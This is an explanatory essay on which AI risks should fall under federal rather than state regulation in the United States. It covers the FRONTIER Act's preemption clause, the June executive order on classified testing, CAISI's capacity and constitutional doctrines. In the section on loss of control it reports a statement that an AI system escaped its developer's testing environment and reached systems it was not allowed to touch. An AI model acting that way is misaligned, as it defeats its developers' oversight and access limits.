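# Which AI risks should be federal? National security limits on state AI regulation in the United States

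## What does it mean to make some AI risks a federal matter?

In the United States, both Congress and the states can regulate artificial intelligence. So far the states have moved faster, and Congress has argued over how much state law to override. Several proposals would leave most AI law to the states, including rules on deepfakes, fraud and children's use of chatbots. Only the federal government would regulate a short list of national security risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems that escape human control.

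Such a division would change who regulates the risk that AI helps someone build a biological weapon. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest AI companies to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including this one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July as H.R. 9925, would move that subject from state to federal control. Section 9 of the bill covers a developer's disclosure of its policies for managing "catastrophic risks", which under Section 2 include help with a biological weapon. No state could "adopt or enforce" a law in that area that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. Companies would still have to publish a safety framework, but the Commerce Department would write the minimum requirements.

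Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the statutes the sponsors meant the clause to target. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The word "new" fits their aim poorly, since SB 53 was already in force when they introduced the bill.

Federal control in this sense still regulates companies and leaves state officials a role. Under the bill as introduced, a state attorney general who opts in would receive companies' reports and could sue for civil penalties, but the state would lose the power to write a different rule.

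### Police power and preemption

A state needs no special grant of authority to legislate against a danger to its residents. It can use its police power, the general authority to protect health, safety and welfare, which also supports building codes, medical licensing and quarantine. But Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, including those over interstate commerce and defence.

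In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) offers a rule of thumb for dividing tasks between the states and the federal government. The states' case is strongest where an issue is purely local and touches the police power, and the federal case is strongest where an issue involves interstate commerce or a federal concern such as national security. Many issues have both local and federal aspects. Bullock's example is airport noise, which comes from an interstate industry and keeps local residents awake. Congress, federal agencies, local governments and the courts took decades to settle who regulates it. A pathogen designed with the help of AI would also be both a local and a federal concern, since it would threaten a state's residents and the country's defence.

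When valid state and federal laws conflict, the Constitution gives priority to the federal law. Lawyers call this displacement of state law "preemption," and it happens in three ways.

- **Express preemption** rests on words in the statute. In 1978 Congress barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services".
- **Field preemption** rests on an inference: federal regulation is so pervasive that courts read it as leaving no room for state rules on the subject. Courts have read the Atomic Energy Act in this way for the construction and operation of nuclear power plants.
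- **Conflict preemption** applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. If a federal rule ordered developers to keep a dangerous test result secret and a state law ordered them to publish it, the state law would give way.

The airline and nuclear cases also show how much state law can survive federal preemption. Bullock points out that the 1978 statute did not affect state rules on liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning or pilot licensing, and that many state laws on nuclear plants also stayed in place. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) similarly find, across a wider set of technologies, that Congress rarely preempts an entire policy area and typically replaces the state rules it removes with federal ones. The latter practice has a legal basis, since the Supreme Court has held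 that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private actors in it.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is an express preemption clause. Without one, courts would have to decide case by case whether field or conflict preemption applies, and the outcome would be harder to predict. Some participants in the debate would accept that uncertainty. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argued at a panel for a strong federal law that matches the best state protections, with ordinary conflict preemption to settle direct clashes between state and federal law (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

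A conflict claim requires a federal law that the state law conflicts with, and the parties dispute what counts as federal law for this purpose. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

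### Ceilings, floors and savings clauses

An express clause also has to specify whether states may go further than the federal rule. Under ceiling preemption, states may not set different or stricter rules on the subject. For example, Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month after that law took effect, Congress and President Obama replaced all such state rules with a far weaker federal standard. Floor preemption sets a minimum and allows stricter state rules, as the federal minimum wage does.

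Congress has also mixed the two. In 1967 it overrode state rules on vehicle pollution but allowed California alone to seek a waiver. For nutrition labels, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount, it let states enforce the federal rules but not change them. The FRONTIER Act would give state attorneys general a similar role.

Much of the dispute over AI is about this choice. When Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier discussion draft in June 2026, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in a statement carried by Roll Call (2026) that it "takes the current floor" and "turns it into a federal ceiling". Carson's "floor" was the protection that states had put in place, as no federal minimum existed. In November Trahan took the opposite approach and published an outline under which the bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective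 ones in force.

A federal floor is harder to administer than it sounds. Suppose the federal statute requires incident reports and audits, and a state requires faster reports but no audits. Someone has to decide whether to compare the two laws duty by duty or as wholes, and who decides matters as much as the standard. A floor also doesn't guarantee the single set of rules that the industry wants from preemption, so a company that sells one model in fifty states could still face different requirements.

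A savings clause limits preemption by listing the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force. The clause in the FRONTIER Act, for instance, saves state laws that protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI, generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI, and regulation of the businesses and people who deploy or use AI systems. However, states may not use their regulation of those who deploy or use AI to impose duties on developers over a model's development, training, evaluation or release.

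Utah's failed HB 286 shows how these parts work together. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and publish a child protection plan for popular chatbots. It would also have let whistleblowers sue them. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar Utah from requiring the incident reports and the parts of the safety plan that concern catastrophic risk. The child protection plan would probably survive under the savings clause. Whistleblower suits appear to fall outside preemption, because Section 9 covers only disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. If the federal law set only a floor, Utah could keep its safety plan and incident reporting requirements if they were more protective than the federal ones.

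### Three meanings of "carve-out"

People on all sides of this debate speak of a "carve-out", and they use the word for three different things.

Making some AI risks a federal matter means taking certain security risks out of state regulation and assigning them to the federal government. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who wrote HB 286, endorsed a version of this split on the panel that Keith reported. He wants states to keep responsibility for children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office described the same kind of change by saying state frontier safety laws would be "federalized".

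"Carve-out" can also mean an exemption for some state laws from a general federal ban. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on almost all state AI regulation. During the debate that followed, the moratorium's supporters added what Bullock calls a carve-out for "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that affect AI only incidentally, as they affect other technologies. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the larger bill. This kind of carve-out returns authority to the states, which is the opposite of what the national security kind does. Savings clauses have the same effect, and journalists often call the one for minors a "child-safety carve-out".

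"Federal" can also mean an exemption for military or intelligence use, so that a statute binding private companies does not bind the armed forces. The FRONTIER Act does roughly this by excluding risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Such an exemption determines what the federal government must do about its own AI, not whether California may regulate a private laboratory.

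Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is a national security carve-out that never uses the words "national security". It uses the term "catastrophic risk" to define which risks are federal. For those risks, it reserves only disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting to the federal government, so a state rule of another kind on the same risk might still be valid.

### The risks and the companies

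**Cybersecurity risk** is the danger that an AI model will help people break into, damage or disable computer systems, or will do so on its own. The FRONTIER Act treats these as separate routes to catastrophe. In the first, a model gives assistance with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available. In the second, it carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. Cybersecurity risk also covers the developer's own security. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output, so anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. The bill lists unauthorized access to weights among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report.

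**CBRNE risk** concerns chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The main fear is that a model could give people without expert training the knowledge to develop such a weapon. Drafters therefore have to separate dangerous help from facts that anyone can find in a library. The FRONTIER Act excludes information that is already publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model of this general type. Its list of weapons includes cyber weapons but not conventional explosives, so it covers CBRN rather than CBRNE.

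**Loss of control** means that an AI system acts outside the authority of its developer or user and that they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Unlike most weapons scenarios, it does not require a malicious person. In a statement that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published when the bill was introduced, Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. As Houchin described it, the system acted outside its developer's authority, but this was a loss of control only if the developer could not promptly stop or correct it. The FRONTIER Act makes "loss of control" a reportable incident but does not define the term.

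These categories overlap. A system that escaped its developer's controls and then attacked a power grid would present both a cybersecurity risk and a loss of control. The categories also include harms much smaller than those the federal bill addresses. The bill treats a single incident as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. An AI-assisted theft from one small business is a cybercrime, but it falls far below that threshold.

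"Frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced models. Legislators need a measurable definition, so they use the amount of computation that went into training. Under the FRONTIER Act, a frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. The bill places heavier duties on richer companies, as this table of its tiers shows. Both amounts cover the preceding 36 months.

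| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum |
| Large frontier developer | above $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | above $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

The June draft used a simpler test of $500 million in annual revenue. Hendrix (2026) expected that test to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

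### The position in December 2026

Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted frontier AI laws, and Congress has enacted no statute that displaces them. The federal attempts of the past year are an executive order, a White House legislative framework and the Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, went to committee on 23 July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to preempt only less stringent state laws, that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and that she may proceed without him. The full text of the new version was still unpublished in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, when any bill the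 current Congress has not passed lapses and would have to be reintroduced. On the panel that Keith reported, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year.

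## Why are these risks said to belong to the federal government?

People who want federal control of AI's national security risks give five main reasons. The table sets out each one as premises and a conclusion.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | A pandemic or a runaway AI system would harm people in many states. No state answers to all of them. | The government that answers to the whole country should set the rules. |
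| Secrecy | Judging how dangerous a model is takes classified knowledge. Only federal agencies hold it. | Federal agencies should do the judging. |
| Foreign affairs | Hostile governments want to steal or exploit American models, and allies want access to them. Only the federal government conducts diplomacy and controls exports. | The federal government should manage these risks. |
| Emergency | An AI emergency could unfold within hours. Contradictory orders would make it worse. | One authority should give the orders. |
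| Capacity | Regulating advanced AI takes technical staff and experience in writing complex rules. The federal government can muster far more of both than any state. | The federal government should do the regulating. |

The table omits the technology industry's most familiar complaint, the cost of complying with different rules in different states, because that complaint applies to any kind of AI law and has no special connection with security.

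All five conclusions are about who should act. To justify a national security carve-out, each argument has to show first that the federal government should regulate the risk, and then that the states should not. American law often separates these two questions. Bank robbery, for example, is both a federal and a state crime, and the FBI's involvement is not treated as a reason for local police to stop investigating.

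The campaign to override state AI laws began before the national security argument for doing so. Bullock (2026) recalls in *Congress Should Do Something* that the White House spent months dismissing national security risks from AI while it tried to preempt state AI safety laws. It changed course after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. This timing is a reason to check whether the security arguments support preemption, though it doesn't make them wrong.

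### Harm that crosses state lines

Utah legislator Doug Fiefia would give catastrophic risks to the federal government because they cross state lines. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe the economic theory behind this kind of division, which assigns a problem to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policies. No state bears the full effects of its policies on pandemics, so a legislature that counted only its own residents' losses would require too little prevention.

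That argument supports a federal rule but gives little reason to remove state ones, because the danger is that state law will be too weak. If California makes a laboratory more careful, people in Ohio are safer too. A federal minimum standard would solve the problem and leave California's law in place.

Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, argues that the effects of state rules also cross borders. Developers do not train a separate version of their leading model for each state, since one training run costs millions or even billions of dollars. A state that regulates training therefore changes the product for the whole country, including for people who cannot vote in that state. Frazier contrasts this with a California law on how farmers raise pigs, since farmers could in theory raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere. He would give the federal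 government exclusive authority over national security and model development, and leave the states to govern how schools, police and hospitals use AI. His model statute would bar state rules on development for three years, though states could apply for waivers.

Frazier's premise supports the second step for laws that change a model, but much more weakly for laws that only require a company to publish something. A safety framework published to comply with California law does not change the model that people use in Ohio, and in 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins found that state bills aimed at the most advanced models mostly required transparency. One exception was a New York bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model in the state if it posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents. A developer might then have had to choose between withholding its model from New York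 and changing it for everyone.

The premise also leads to a different boundary from Fiefia's. A child-safety rule that forces a company to retrain its model spills over into other states as much as a rule about pathogens does. Applied consistently, Frazier's argument separates developing AI from using it, and gives no reason to single out security.

Fiefia does not take the second step. Keith reports that Fiefia plans to bring his own safety bill, HB 286, back next session. On the same panel, Fiefia argued that states have stepped in because Congress has not acted, and he objected to a three-year bar on state law, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". His position is consistent if the federal government has priority in regulating catastrophic risk but states may act until it does. It does not support a federal law that removes state rules and puts little in their place.

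### Classified knowledge

The secrecy argument became federal policy on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

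The government has practical reasons to classify such a test. A public version could show attackers which abilities worry the government most, or reveal what American intelligence knows about unpatched software. Some developers also accept that the government knows things they do not. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models. In News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, Microsoft's Natasha Crampton says CAISI has national security expertise that complements the company's own testing.

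This supports a federal role in judging how dangerous a model is, but it is less clear how much of that work must be secret. CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in June after press reports that the administration had ordered CAISI to stop publishing. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises the NSA's expertise but asks the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because open findings help American researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

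The argument excludes the states only if one of two extra premises is true. The first is that state regulators would have to know classified information. They would need it to set their own danger threshold for hacking ability, but a state law can instead identify the companies it covers by computing power and revenue, which are not classified.

The other possible premise is that state disclosure rules would expose secrets. This could happen if the NSA shared a classified assessment with a developer. But a state can let companies redact classified material, and conflict preemption already covers any remaining direct conflict with federal law. The secrecy argument therefore justifies an exception to state disclosure rules but gives little reason to abolish them.

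Secrecy also makes it harder for states to trust the federal government to handle these risks. If federal testers do not publish, a governor cannot tell whether they found a danger or did anything about it. The disclosures that state law requires from companies then become more valuable to the public.

### Adversaries and allies

American AI companies are targets for foreign governments. Budd's letter warns that adversaries could steal AI technology, or could corrupt training data and plant malicious instructions to disrupt American systems. One stated aim of the June order is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. The June discussion draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill would also have directed two federal bodies to form "alliances or coalitions" with friendly governments on AI research and technical standards. California cannot negotiate with Beijing or decide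 which foreign governments see an unreleased model, so the first step of the argument, that these risks belong to the federal government, is easy to accept.

For the second step, Frazier also argues that state laws that slow American developers would leave the country with second-rate AI, and therefore less able to detect foreign cyberattacks or Russian deepfakes. If he is right, a state safety law meant to protect the public could weaken national defence.

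The premise's strength depends on how much state laws slow developers down. Bullock says that California's SB 53 imposes very few obligations, and that Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms. Publishing a document like that is unlikely to decide a contest with China. A state licensing system that held up every release for months might do real damage. But a slow federal licensing system might do the same, so the objection counts against heavy regulation at either level.

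State rules can also help against adversaries. A state law that led a laboratory to guard its model weights more carefully would serve the order's aim of preventing theft. The foreign affairs argument supports excluding states most clearly when a state tries to conduct foreign policy itself, for instance by deciding which foreign customers may use a model. A state does not conduct foreign policy by requiring a laboratory to publish a safety plan.

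### One decision-maker in an emergency

The best evidence for the emergency argument comes from the events of this spring. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes how the White House hastily set up a task force in the days after the release of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs into an impromptu meeting. Weeks later CISA, which is responsible for defending critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force another Anthropic model, Fable 5, off the market. Bullock concludes from that episode that Congress should create a proper procedure, because officials were improvising with powers not designed for AI.

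The June order sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Central coordination makes sense here because announcing a flaw before a patch exists would help attackers.

Of the five arguments, this one comes closest to justifying the exclusion of the states on its own, but only from decisions about whether to suspend or restore a model in a crisis. Suppose a model has found thousands of flaws in hospital software. Federal officials want to keep it running so that defenders can finish the repairs, but a state orders the developer to shut it down. The company cannot obey both, and people could die while courts decide. Congress would have good reason to give a single federal official the power to suspend or restore a model in a crisis and to bar contrary state orders.

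Companies carry out duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents before an emergency or alongside the response to it, and a report to a state office need not contradict federal instructions. States also have to deal with the local consequences of an incident. The order tells CISA to help state and local authorities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It would be odd to give a state tools to defend its water systems but prevent it from learning that a model had attacked them.

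The argument also assumes that the federal government would take a unified position, which it did not do in the Fable case. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Chris Fall, who then led CAISI, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the tests appear to have had little influence. Excluding the states from regulation would not settle which federal official is in charge.

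### Bullock's capacity argument

Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, gives the most developed argument for federal action. It has five steps.

1. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within the next ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, serious regulation may be necessary.
3. The federal government will almost certainly have to do this work. It has orders of magnitude more expertise and resources than state governments, and no other body could realistically take on such complex, high-stakes security projects.
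4. Building that competence takes longer than days or even months.
5. The federal government should therefore start building it aggressively now.

Bullock illustrates the third step with audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of AI companies, but the companies choose and pay their own auditors. He expects the auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. A regulator could prevent this by licensing auditors and setting rules on conflicts of interest, but the statute gives no Illinois agency explicit power to write such rules. The June discussion draft would have given CAISI that power. New York's RAISE Act does give a state agency some authority to write rules, but Bullock doubts that a financial regulator in New York could oversee Californian software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

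The argument passes the first step of the test if its forecast about AI is even roughly right. But its conclusion is that federal officials should gain expertise and staff, which does not require the states to do anything differently. State regulators may add little to the work of a stronger federal regulator, but that is a poor reason to ban state regulation.

The argument would be stronger if Congress would create a strong federal regulator only in exchange for preemption. Bullock accepts a limited version of that bargain. He would trade state rules on catastrophic risk audits, transparency and incident reporting for robust federal rules on the same subjects, which he calls "a very reasonable compromise". But he judged the June draft harmful on balance because its preemption reached far beyond those subjects. He also feared that Congress would not update the law as AI advanced, and that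 states, which have found it easier to pass AI laws, would have lost the power to do so.

### How much capacity does the federal government have?

The third step of Bullock's argument is about what the federal government could do, and in the fourth Bullock concedes that it has yet to build much of what it needs. For a state deciding whether to give up its own law, the federal government's current capacity matters as much as its potential.

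CAISI is the main civilian body, set up by the Biden administration in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed by the Trump administration in 2025. Its strongest asset is its access to developers' models. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do without them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government, gives feedback.

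OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concludes that every major American frontier laboratory now takes part, although Meta is not among the five companies it names. All five participate voluntarily, and Transformer points out that nobody in government or at the companies is legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

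The centre's most obvious weakness is its funding. IFP puts this at about $15 million for fiscal 2026, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan. Proposals to increase it vary widely.

| Annual budget for CAISI | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, including the loan | about $15 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, a separate House bill | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the centre | $26 million |
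| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for all the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan | $84 million |
| June discussion draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill | $100 million |

Obernolte also proposed a $100 million amendment to the AI Security and Innovation Act. FedScoop reports that he withdrew it and said nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer reports that a House rule limited the figure to $20 million.

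Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work to CAISI, with almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. In the reports that accompanied GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, the companies credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because companies choose what to put in these reports. Transformer also describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

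The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started in April. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his replacement, Fall, resigned in July after three months. By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more money and influence.

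The security agencies are far better equipped, so a fair assessment of federal capacity includes them. The June order gives the NSA the decisive role in judging cyber capabilities and requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department, among others. But the order provides for classified testing only of cyber capabilities, with no comparable process for biological weapons or loss of control. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for weapons of mass destruction with partners such as the Department of Energy, but CAISI lacks the staff and money this would require.

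The record shows that much of the federal advantage, which is strongest in cyber, has yet to be realized. California and New York would not necessarily do better, and Bullock's comparison may well hold even though CAISI is small and unsettled.

### Voluntary testing since June

The June order also called for a voluntary framework for testing models before release. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom they choose together. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

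The agencies had 60 days to design the framework, and a White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the administration briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It did not plan to publish the document, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies did not know what was in it. It was also unclear whether any allied government could become a trusted partner. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models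 remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell where the threshold lies or what happens when a model fails.

Some AI companies cooperated with the government before the framework existed. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and that Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model.

A separate voluntary accord followed on 29 September, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. No statute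 backs the accord, and Bullock's worry about Illinois also applies here because the companies will hire the auditors themselves.

Supporters of state law can fairly answer that none of this replaces a statute. Developers can decline to take part in the testing framework. By its own terms, the order authorizes no mandatory licensing and creates no rights enforceable in court. A later president can also cancel it, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026), Ben Buchanan, who helped write the Biden administration's voluntary pledges in 2023, says officials already knew then that pledges alone would not be enough.

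Calling the programme "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. The Next Web calls the combination of secret thresholds and a 30-day preview a de facto gate, and after the export order on Fable 5, a developer might not feel free to refuse. But this pressure depends on who holds office, and it gives the public nothing to enforce. The programme's main advantage is that officials can examine a dangerous model before its release, which no published safety framework can match. That is a good reason to have federal testing in addition to state disclosure laws.

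The objection is weaker against a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which would impose binding federal duties, but the strength of those duties would depend on the Commerce Department. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock thinks a federal law could still be worth having, because a more willing administration could use the powers it created. A state that had given up its own law in exchange would have to wait for such an administration.

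## Does the Constitution already keep states out of national security?

The Constitution contains no general rule against state laws that touch on national security. It does forbid states a few things outright: they may not make treaties, and without Congress's consent they may not keep troops in peacetime or go to war unless they face invasion or imminent danger. If it also reserved national security risks to the federal government, Congress would not need to write a carve-out, because a developer could ask a court to strike down a state's AI safety law. As it stands, a challenger would have to rely on doctrines that the Supreme Court developed in disputes over inheritances, pork sales, trade sanctions, old insurance policies and a veteran's job.

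A useful test of these doctrines is a state rule requiring a frontier developer to publish its plan for preventing its models from helping anyone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. California's SB 53 contains a duty of this kind. The rule does not stop the developer from training or releasing a model, and SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to protect national security.

### Foreign affairs

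*Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) gives challengers of state laws their broadest principle. An Oregon resident died without a will, leaving heirs in East Germany. Oregon let foreigners inherit only if their own country gave Americans matching rights and would not confiscate the money. Oregon judges therefore had to decide how far they trusted communist governments. The Supreme Court struck down the law as an intrusion into foreign affairs, without finding a conflict with any federal statute or treaty, even though the Justice Department had said that the law did not unduly interfere with diplomacy.

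The Supreme Court has not since struck down a state law on this ground alone, but lower courts have. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California, used the same reasoning against a California law that revived insurance claims by heirs of Armenian Genocide victims. The doctrine therefore remains usable in the court most likely to hear a case about SB 53. But it fits the publication rule badly, because no California official has to judge a foreign government to enforce the rule, and a passage in the plan about foreign spies would affect diplomacy only incidentally. A state law that barred developers from serving customers in countries the state considered hostile would be much more vulnerable.

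In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a Massachusetts law was invalid because it obstructed a federal statute. The state law, passed in 1996, restricted state agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. Three months later, Congress imposed its own sanctions on Burma and let the President tighten or lift them as conditions changed. The Court reasoned that the President could not offer Burma relief from pressure that Massachusetts kept up. It declined to decide whether the state law would have been valid without the federal statute.

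A developer that relied on *Crosby* would need to identify a federal statute that the publication rule obstructs. Export control law, which the Commerce Department used against Fable 5, is the obvious candidate. But a general description of how a company tests for weapons risks is unlikely to contain technical details that export controls bar from publication, and the company can redact any that appear.

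The challenge is strongest under *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), because the Supreme Court struck down a disclosure law in that case. California required insurers to disclose details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could claim unpaid benefits. The federal government preferred voluntary settlement. President Clinton had agreed with Germany that a German foundation would pay compensation, and American officials had urged insurers to settle through an international commission. The Court held, five to four, that California's compulsory disclosure conflicted with this policy, even though neither the agreement nor any statute expressly overrode state law.

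A developer could compare *Garamendi* to a dispute over the voluntary testing programme that Trump's June order created, because in both the federal government prefers cooperation while a state compels companies to disclose. But there are two large differences. The federal policy in *Garamendi* rested on agreements with foreign governments over claims against mostly foreign companies, while the testing programme is an arrangement between the government and American developers. The Court also considered California's interest in the old European insurance policies weak, and the state's interest in keeping its residents alive is much stronger.

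The Court narrowed *Garamendi* five years later, in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of Mexican prisoners whom police had not told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply. The Court held that the memorandum did not bind Texas, and it described the *Garamendi* line of cases as narrow and concerned with settling international claims. Since a president could not override state procedure to honour a treaty obligation, a domestic testing programme is unlikely to override SB 53. The case against the publication rule would be stronger if the President promised allied governments, in a formal agreement, that developers' weapons plans would stay confidential.

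### War powers

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and to raise armies. *Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022) is the Supreme Court's strongest recent statement of how that power limits the states. Le Roy Torres, a Texas state trooper and army reservist, came home from Iraq with lungs damaged by smoke from burning waste. He could no longer work as a trooper, and Texas did not give him the different job he asked for. He sued under a federal law that protects returning service members' jobs, and Texas claimed immunity. The Court ruled for Torres 5–4, holding that the states, on joining the Union, had agreed to give up their immunity when Congress legislates to build and maintain the armed forces.

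*Torres* offers far more support for a future federal statute than for a lawsuit today. The state lost because Congress had passed a law that gave Torres a right to sue. The decision does not invalidate a state law merely because it deals with a danger that also concerns the military. States punish people who make bombs or poison their neighbours, and in *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Court read a federal chemical weapons statute narrowly to leave an ordinary local poisoning to state law.

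Without a statute, the war powers are the weakest basis for attacking the publication rule. But states may not directly regulate the federal government's operations, so California could not require the Pentagon to publish a safety plan for a military model.

### Interstate commerce

Courts also read Congress's power over interstate commerce as an unwritten limit on the states, even where Congress has passed no law. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly prevents states from favouring their own businesses over competitors elsewhere. Courts can also apply a balancing test from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* explains that a state law is void under this test if it unduly burdens interstate commerce relative to its local benefits.

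The leading modern case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned the California pig law that Frazier contrasts with AI regulation. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small enclosures. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The producers argued that supply chains were so integrated that California was in effect setting rules for farms in Iowa. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with large effects elsewhere. The Court dismissed the producers' claim that the burden was excessive by five votes to four, although a majority of the justices preserved the balancing test for other cases.

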